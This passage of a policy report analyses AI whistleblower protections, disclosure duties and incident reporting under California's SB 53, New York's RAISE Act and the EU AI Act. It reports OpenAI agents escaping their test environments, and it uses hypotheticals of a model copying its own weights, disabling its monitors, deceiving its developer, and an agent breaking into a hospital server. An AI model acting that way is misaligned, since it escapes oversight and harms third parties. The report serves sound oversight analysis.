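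Someone then has to triage the report, which means deciding how serious and urgent it is. Triage has to separate serious warnings, such as one about a pathogen, from minor workplace complaints. Ganz and Koch want the channel to be independent of executive management and the legal team, preferably under the board. An executive who has promised a Monday release has a reason to classify the warning as a routine technical disagreement, and a company lawyer's job is to protect the company.

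An outside report to OpenAI shows that triage can fail without any ill will. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chat logs. The report sat in OpenAI's official programme until one of the foundation's analysts contacted the company's security chief and friends who worked there, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article of 29 September. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Someone without friends at the company might have waited much longer for a fix.

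If the report passes triage, an investigator has to find out whether it is right. At Tarn, that means reading the test logs, asking why the second test was easier than the first, and perhaps running a harder one. The investigator needs enough technical knowledge to judge the answer and should not be the person who approved the test.

The investigator should then tell the head of testing what happened. Without feedback, she cannot know whether the company is investigating carefully or has ignored her email, and she may go to the attorney general when the company is already acting. SB 53 requires monthly updates on the status of the investigation and the company's response. A monthly update suits a slow inquiry, but here Tarn could release the model on Monday and send its first update weeks later.

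Finally, SB 53 requires that officers and directors see the disclosures and the responses at least once a quarter, except that those accused of wrongdoing do not receive the reports about themselves. Ganz and Koch would add an option to report directly to the board. That option would matter more to the head of testing than the quarterly summary, because only someone senior to the chief executive could delay the release.

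SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to provide the channel, and only covered employees can use it. The process must be "reasonable", but the law does not specify who must investigate, how soon the investigation must start, or what must happen to a release in the meantime, so Tarn could meet every deadline and still ignore the warning.

Companies have published little about their internal channels. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that it was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. AIWI is campaigning for the others to publish theirs. Employees can compare their treatment with what a published policy promised, but outsiders cannot learn from it how many reports a company receives, how long they take to handle, or how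 many change a decision.

### Dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues give both accounts and concede that almost no one could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

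The timing is suspicious, but it is the only public evidence of a link. California's 90-day presumption could help her, but only if her report was protected. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would not cover an objection to a launch that was unwise but legal, and harm to children from a chatbot is unlikely to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

The second case concerns Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three employees who worked on safety and alignment. OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed them. In a statement printed in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Geo News added that the allegations included sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

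Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

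Balesni gave a similar account, writing that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he denied this and invited the company to put any specific concern in writing. Wang said the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

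OpenAI answered on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in a public letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reprints the full statement, which does not specify what information the three mishandled.

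The two accounts could both be true. Balesni denies sharing intellectual property, while OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling "sensitive information", which is a broader category. Saunders's distinction from 2024 applies here. An employee could tell METR about an internal discussion, reveal nothing useful to a competitor, and still break a company rule.

Even if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for what he told METR, SB 53 might not protect him, because its list of approved recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. His warnings to his superiors give him a better argument, if they described a danger the law covers. If he linked those warnings to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce the details it has so far withheld. Until a court or another outside body examines those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the dismissal was retaliation.

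The researchers also said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible whatever OpenAI's motive, since employees who do not know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal may avoid all such conversations. But nobody has measured the effect, and the claim comes from people in a dispute with the company.

### Resignations and ignored warnings

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had worked there for four months and was two months away from his first shares vesting. He gave up those shares but still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

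Coxon did not report any wrongdoing, although the headline of Mills's article calls him a whistleblower. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but was worried about what competition would lead it to do later. He found the company's safety work sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report. He thought no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

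Coxon did not allege retaliation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A senior employee's public agreement with a departing critic is some evidence of Anthropic's tolerance for general warnings, but little evidence of how it would treat a junior employee who disclosed a bad test result.

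David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned in late September. In an Atlantic essay, he wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it moved from one launch to the next. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

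Robinson's essay is evidence about OpenAI's safety culture from someone well placed to judge it, but he did not claim that the company had punished him. Under the agreement OpenAI used before May 2024, a departing employee who published such an essay would have risked losing vested shares.

The New York Times article describes a different failure. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told top executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. A spokesperson said the company took all such reports seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

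Nobody in the article alleges retaliation over these emails. The employees spoke, the warning reached people with the power to act, and nothing changed. Neither protection from dismissal nor an anonymous reporting form would have helped. The article relies partly on messages the newspaper saw and partly on unnamed employees, and it cannot establish that closer monitoring would have prevented the breach. However, OpenAI's own account partly supports the employees. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

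### Evidence from corporate fraud

Most research on whistleblowing concerns fraud, where investigators can later establish what happened. Citing a law review article, Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowing uncovers 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5 per cent. These figures closely match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, which found 39.1 per cent for tips and 16.5 per cent for internal audits.

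But some tips come from customers, suppliers and competitors rather than from employees blowing the whistle. Employees sent about half of the tips in that survey, so their tips uncovered about a fifth of the frauds. The association's 2024 survey, which covered 1,921 cases, had similar results, with tips uncovering 43 per cent of the frauds and employees sending 52 per cent of the tips. In both surveys, examiners described cases they had investigated themselves, so the figures leave out undetected frauds.

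Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a similar share by another method in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had revealed each one. Employees revealed 17 per cent of the cases, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, 7 per cent.

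They also found that in 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower had, by their own account, been dismissed, forced out or given substantially different duties. This figure leaves out employees who stayed anonymous or who persuaded their managers to fix the problem quietly, so it probably overstates the risk of an ordinary report.

Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees uncovered 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers from a fraudulent company, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap is large, though health care differs from other industries in other ways too.

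Since 2010 Congress has offered rewards for reports of securities fraud. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In the 2024 financial year it awarded about $255 million to 47 people. It received more than 24,000 tips that year, but two people sent over 14,000 of them, so the number of tips is a poor measure of how well the programme works.

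Rewards could also attract false reports. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested this in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using whistleblower lawsuits over fraud against the federal government. Some appeals courts had made such lawsuits more rewarding than others had. Where the incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, both shares should have fallen.

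Internal reports have a weaker but still encouraging record. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used data from a large provider of corporate hotlines. They found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid smaller fines and settlements. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, or better-run companies may have encouraged more reporting.

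### How far the evidence applies to AI

The fraud studies may understate how much AI insiders matter. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's sample, people other than employees uncovered more than four-fifths of the frauds. Journalists can read a company's accounts, and customers notice when they have been cheated. But almost nobody outside Tarn can see a pathogen test on an unreleased model, so if the staff say nothing, outsiders may have no other way to find out.

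Other differences make the evidence weaker. An investigator can check a fraud report against bank records, but a warning about a model is often a forecast. If the head of testing says that Tarn 4 is too dangerous to release and Tarn delays it, nobody may ever know whether she was right. An agency that receives her report has to judge it before there is any harm to investigate, which is why Ganz and Koch want such agencies to have technical expertise. The study of false claims offers little reassurance here, because it measured success by government intervention and settlements.

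Anonymity is also harder to preserve at an AI company, where the content of a specific and useful warning may identify its author. By contrast, someone who calls a hotline about a bad loan at a bank with 50,000 employees is one of thousands of people who might know about it.

Rewards would need redesigning too. Neither SB 53 nor the federal whistleblower bill offers any. SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, so an SEC-style share of one penalty would be at most $300,000, less than the median annual pay of an engineer at Anthropic. The SEC's own programme would pay nothing, because it requires penalties above $1 million. A fixed payment would not depend on the size of the penalty, but an official would have to decide which warnings deserved one when no accident had happened.

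Direct evidence from AI companies may start to become available in 2027, when SB 53 requires California's attorney general to begin publishing annual, anonymised information about the reports received from covered employees. This information will not include reports that stay inside the companies.

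## Notice: what developers must publish and what they must tell governments

Whistleblowing depends on one person's decision to speak, but developers give routine notice on a schedule, whether or not anyone at the company is worried. They publish some of it on their websites and send the rest confidentially to governments.

### What a safety framework must contain

California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. According to the text in AGORA, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

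- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying safeguards when tests show such a risk;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
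- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or alteration;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry out the plan;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets round its oversight.

Tarn's framework might set its pathogen threshold at 2 successes in 100 attempts. Tarn 4 helped in 4 of 100, so Tarn would have to apply whatever safeguards it had promised in the framework. But Tarn chose that figure, and the law would also have let it give no figure and write only that it acts when a model gives "meaningful help". A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill "a very light-touch approach".

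New York's RAISE Act covers the same ten topics. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* calls the two states' frameworks identical, but Kodama and Chen write that New York's must be more detailed.

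Both readings have some basis. The topics match almost word for word, but the New York State Senate's text requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A sentence about "meaningful help" describes an approach, but a New York court might not accept it as a detailed account. New York's new oversight office can also write rules and add publication requirements. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such power over frameworks.

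In both states the developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

### What a transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, either before or at its release. The basic version gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions, but no information about whether the model is dangerous.

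Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put this in a system card or model card, the technical documents that many companies already publish with their models.

The word "summaries" allows very different levels of detail. Tarn could report that its model helped with a pathogen in 4 of 100 attempts before Tarn added the filter and 1 of 100 afterwards, and describe both tests. Or it could write that testing found some risk and that new safeguards reduced it. The second version is true, and neither state's law clearly rules it out, but nobody outside Tarn could use it to judge the release.

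Developers also influence when a new report is due, because each framework explains how the company decides that it has "substantially modified" a model. If Tarn counts only major retraining, a run of small updates could make Tarn 4 noticeably better at biology without requiring a new report.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

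### How publication makes a promise binding

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The promise was voluntary, with no penalty for a company that ignored its own framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and forbids them from making materially false statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. New York has the same two rules. Both states allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York allows up to $3 million for later ones.

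Suppose Tarn's framework promises outside testers a month with every new model, and Tarn gives them a week. California's attorney general would have to prove only that Tarn broke its promise, not that the model was dangerous or that a month was the right length. Experts might disagree about those questions for years. If Tarn had also announced that it followed its framework, the announcement could be a separate violation.

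The fines in both statutes apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer faces no fine under either statute if it fails to publish its transparency report or misleads the public about catastrophic risk.

A company can also change its promise. If the 30-day rule is read literally, Tarn could decide on Friday to cut the testing period to one week, release the model on Monday and publish the change almost a month later. Monday's transparency report would have to summarise the extent of outside testing, so a careful reader might notice the cut. The rule is still better than nothing, because Tarn has to give a reason in public and anyone can compare the old and new versions.

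### The EU's two-week notice

The EU requires notice earlier, often before a model exists. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the company learns that it will.

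Companies reserve computing power long before they use it, so they usually know in advance roughly how much a model will need. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they should estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. If a company estimates on 1 February that its next model will need 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it has until 15 February to notify the Commission.

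Tarn can contest the classification in the same notice. It must show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that wasted most of its computation on a poor training method could present test results showing that its model performs far below the leading ones. The safety duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument, since Kodama and Chen describe every company above the threshold as bound unless the EU's AI Office gives it a waiver.

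The Commission can also designate a model that its provider did not report, or one that falls below the threshold but has comparable capabilities. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Under the Act, the Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework and, around the time of release, a model report that includes test results and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show compliance in another way and may face more requests for information. The Code asks companies to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU regulator therefore receives more information than California's, though the public may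 receive less in Europe than in California.

The EU rules have a large gap for models that a company never sells. Under a recital of the Act, a provider's own model does not count as placed on the market if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that keeps its best model for its own research could rely on this exclusion.

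### Summaries of risk from internal use

Laws in California and New York partly address this. A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. If Tarn used an unreleased model with access to its servers to write code for its next model, the summary should show whether Tarn has considered that the unreleased model could copy its own weights or disable the software that monitors it.

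By default, developers in California and New York submit a summary every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the state has to agree. Under state guidance described in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the New York summary is due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter.

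A duty to summarise "any assessment" does not itself require the developer to carry one out. But the developer must describe in its framework how it assesses internal risks, and must follow that framework. So if Tarn commits in its framework to an assessment every six months, the state may receive nothing new every other quarter.

Both states keep the summaries out of public records. SB 53 requires California's office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the office's required annual public report covers incidents but not internal use. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies, and its own annual report, due from 2028, may include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. Neither law specifies what an official should do if a summary is alarming.

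### Registration in New York

Of the two states, only New York makes developers register. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses and three contact people. A private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the developer transfers ownership of the model.

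Unlike a licensing regime, the Act gives the state no grounds to refuse a company that files a complete statement and pays its share of the office's costs. A company that does not file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

The benefit is modest. The state will publish the names of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will know which large developers consider themselves covered, and officials will know whom to call during an incident. The statement need not list a company's models or their compute, although the office can ask for more information.

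The registration portal opened on 10 November, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. The oversight office behind it, DIGIT, is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

### South Korea's compute-based duties

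South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A decree sets the compute threshold for its safety duties at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. A company whose system meets these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must also submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office need a local representative to handle the filing.

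In Korea, companies report what they have done about a risk, whereas in the EU they first notify officials that a large model is coming. Korea's penalties are small, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### The federal reporting scheme of 2023

The United States also once required developers to give early warning. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

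The reports had to cover planned and current training, the security around it, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

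In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to require the reports every quarter. A company would have had to say whether, in the next six months, it planned to train a model above the threshold or acquire a cluster above a set size. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

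President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rule. The laws that California and New York have passed since then don't require notice of planned training. An American company is therefore legally required to tell the European Commission about a large training run, but has no comparable duty to tell the US federal government or either state.

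The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 25 June 2026, would restore part of the scheme. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovery. Commerce would decide which models the law covers and would have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

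The unusual part of Moran's bill is the duty to report capabilities. Under SB 53, if Tarn finds that a model helps with a pathogen in 4 of 100 attempts, it can wait until it releases the model to mention this. Under Moran's bill, it might have to tell Commerce within a week, perhaps months before release. Whether 4 in 100 counts as dangerous would depend on reporting thresholds, which Commerce would set after consulting developers and other experts. The bill would not require notice of training plans, and a developer that runs few tests would find few capabilities to report.

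### One model's calendar

Suppose Tarn, a large developer that has signed the EU Code, plans to sell its next model, Tarn 6, in California, New York and Europe. It trains the model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, above both the American and the EU thresholds, uses it internally for three months and then releases it. Tarn sends its California summaries on the last day of each quarter. Nothing goes wrong, so the separate deadlines for incident reports do not apply.

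| Date in 2027 | At Tarn | Notice due | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Older models are on sale | Registration in New York | Tarn's plans for new models |
| 1 February | Tarn estimates the compute for Tarn 6 | Notice to the European Commission by 15 February | The training run, to American authorities |
| 1 May | Training has ended and staff start using Tarn 6 | None | Early test results; what staff use the model for |
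| 30 June | Two months of internal use | Summary to California | The tests behind the summary |
| 30 July | Almost three months of internal use | Summary to New York for April to June | Use of the model in July |
| 2 August | Tarn releases Tarn 6 | Public transparency report; model report to the EU's AI Office | Full test results, to the public and American authorities |
| 30 September | Tarn 6 is on sale | Summary to California, covering July | The tests behind the summary |
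| 30 October | Tarn 6 is on sale | Summary to New York for July to September | The tests behind the summary |

American authorities learn of Tarn 6 at the end of June, after staff have used it for two months. Any assessment Tarn makes in July, the last month before release, reaches California eight weeks after release and New York almost three months after. The public may learn nothing before August unless the Commission adds the model to its list.

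Nobody outside Tarn has a routine right to know about risks during training. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI proposed that California's SB 53 should require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for signs that the models might break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would give a company more to report, but would not by itself require earlier notice.

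### How complete the published documents are

Before SB 53 took effect, companies sometimes released important models without any safety document. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model. The American laws now require a report by the day of release, but a company can still argue that a model falls outside the definition.

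Several studies have graded the existing documents. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

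The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has decades of accident data and AI companies have almost none. That does less to explain the figure of 52 per cent, because even the best framework omitted many things that at least one competitor had already written down.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of subjects, including training data, compute and the effects of a model after release. The companies it assessed scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The questions had changed since then, so the fall may not be entirely due to greater secrecy. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, which suggests that a company can disclose this information if it wants to, though IBM does not train models as large as xAI's and has less to hide about dangerous capabilities.

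The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index found that only three of seven leading companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities that pose large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons.

Products built on the models may be less well documented than the models themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Some of these agents run on models that have their own system cards, and the American transparency reports cover models. But an agent with access to email and a web browser can do damage that testing the model alone would not reveal.

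Most of this evidence describes documents from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it shows what companies disclosed voluntarily. Later researchers can use it as a baseline, and it supports the finding in both states' laws that voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient".

New York has created an institution that could keep checking developers' frameworks. A new centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. More than 80 scientists will contribute, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that they can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models.

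### Does disclosure reward vague promises?

Bullock and Arnold's warning about weaker policies applies to the whole framework system. The attorney general can enforce a limit of 2 successes in 100 attempts but can hardly enforce a promise of "appropriate safeguards", so the law can punish the more careful company while the vaguer one goes unpunished.

Companies had reasons to hedge their commitments even without the law. In the April 2025 version of its framework, published five months before SB 53 passed, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The low scores in SaferAI's study also date from a time when no company faced a fine for breaking its plan. Legal risk adds to a problem that competition had already created, but the studies cannot show how much.

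Defenders of disclosure can reply that readers can at least see when a plan is vague. A company has to publish something on all ten topics, so customers, journalists and rivals can compare its answers with better ones. That puts some pressure on companies that care about their reputation for safety, but xAI's score of 14 suggests that others will tolerate a low score.

A stronger reply is to limit how vague a plan may be. New York's requirement to write "in detail" does this a little. California may go much further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require independent verification of the frameworks (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, propose that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards (Random Lengths News, *California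 Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

A baseline would largely answer the objection, because Tarn could no longer escape a duty by promising less. It would also be a substantive rule, because officials would have to decide how much help with pathogens is too much. Under current law, the objection is good against California's framework duty but weaker against its transparency reports, which must include results even when the framework promises very little.

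### Does published detail help attackers and competitors?

A safety report can help people who want to misuse a model. The wording that gets past Tarn's filter would clearly help them, so Tarn should not publish it. Even a failure rate can help, because it can suggest that repeated attempts will succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 100 chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

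But an attacker can also find that out by trying. Outside researchers can learn from the same figure that the filter is not enough by itself, and that Tarn ought to block users who make dozens of similar requests. The danger comes mostly from the details of the attack, and the American laws require only summaries and let developers redact information for public safety.

Competitors would learn little from these reports. A rival would like to know how Tarn selected its training data or got more capability out of the same computation, but neither state requires a transparency report to include that. Rivals might learn how Tarn designs its tests, though the public would benefit if they copied those designs.

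Companies can use redactions to hide embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. They have to state a reason, but readers cannot check it without seeing the missing text. In California, the company keeps that text for five years, and SB 53 does not require it to show the text to an official. The EU Code's approach is better because companies send the AI Office an unredacted copy. New York could move in the same direction without new legislation, since the RAISE Act lets DIGIT consider rules requiring developers to send their frameworks to the state.

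## Incident reporting: what must be reported, and how fast

Routine notice covers risks a developer already knows about, while an incident report covers an event, often one that nobody at the company expected. The law therefore has to specify in advance which events are serious enough to report. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its own incident-reporting law two months later, and New York followed.

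### The parts of a reporting duty

Suppose an agent built on Tarn 6 escapes its test environment on 1 March and copies files from a hospital's server. Tarn's engineers notice strange network traffic on 9 March and confirm on 12 March that their agent caused it. Six parts of the law determine who hears about this and when.

Whether Tarn has to report depends on how the law defines an incident. The definition can be based on harm (a patient was injured), on the event itself (an agent left its test environment), or on a judgement about risk. Harm is the easiest of these to verify, but a law that requires reports only after harm occurs produces no early warnings.

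The law then has to say which event starts the reporting period. It cannot sensibly start on 1 March, because Tarn did not yet know that anything had happened. If it starts on 12 March, when Tarn was certain, a company can delay its report by investigating slowly. If it starts on 9 March, Tarn may have to report something that turns out to be a faulty router.

A short deadline gets a warning out while other people can still protect themselves, but the first report will be partly guesswork. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests asking for a simple notice first where a full report would distract the company from fixing the problem.

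Reports should go to someone who can act on them. None of the three AI regimes compared below requires Tarn to tell the hospital, although data breach laws might.

Confidentiality encourages candour, since Tarn will write more freely if rivals and journalists cannot read the report. But it also prevents outsiders from checking what the agency did with it. How the agency uses reports matters most, because an unread report creates work for the company without protecting anyone.

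### Three regimes compared

The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA, an account of the RAISE Act by the risk and insurance publisher IRMI, and Kodama and Chen's guide to the EU's Code of Practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
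| Reportable events | Unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach |
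| Harm threshold | One injury for weights or loss of control; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for catastrophic risk; no actual harm for deception | Same as California | One death; otherwise "serious" harm or disruption |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
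| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
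| Contents | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Root cause, chain of events, corrective measures |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | At least every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Confidential under the AI Act |
| Use | Office reviews reports and may send them to other government bodies; anonymised annual report from 2027 | Much the same; annual report from 2028 | AI Office uses them in supervision and may share them abroad under confidentiality agreements |

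Suppose that poisoners get past Tarn 4's filter and kill 20 people with the model's help. Nobody stole the weights and Tarn did not lose control of the model, so only the category for catastrophic risk could apply, and 20 deaths fall short of its threshold of 50. Neither American law would clearly require a report. In the EU, a single death is enough to require one, and Tarn would have ten days to file it.

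The 24-hour rule is also narrow, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. The rule is therefore useful mainly when people have been hurt and more are in danger. If a model is about to hurt somebody for the first time, the rule applies only if the incident fits the fourth category, deception.

New York's main improvement is its deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay reporting by declining to reach a conclusion. In the hospital case, the 72 hours would start by 12 March at the latest, and might start on 9 March if the traffic pointed clearly enough to Tarn's agent. But New York copied California's definitions, so the shorter deadline applies to the same small set of events.

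An American incident report has only four required items. They include the date of the incident but not the date when the developer discovered it, so an official can't tell from the report whether the developer met a deadline that runs from discovery.

### The EU definition and near misses

The EU list in the table is longer than California's, but part of it is legally uncertain. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the whole duty depends on the meaning of "serious incident", and that the Act defines the term for a different purpose.

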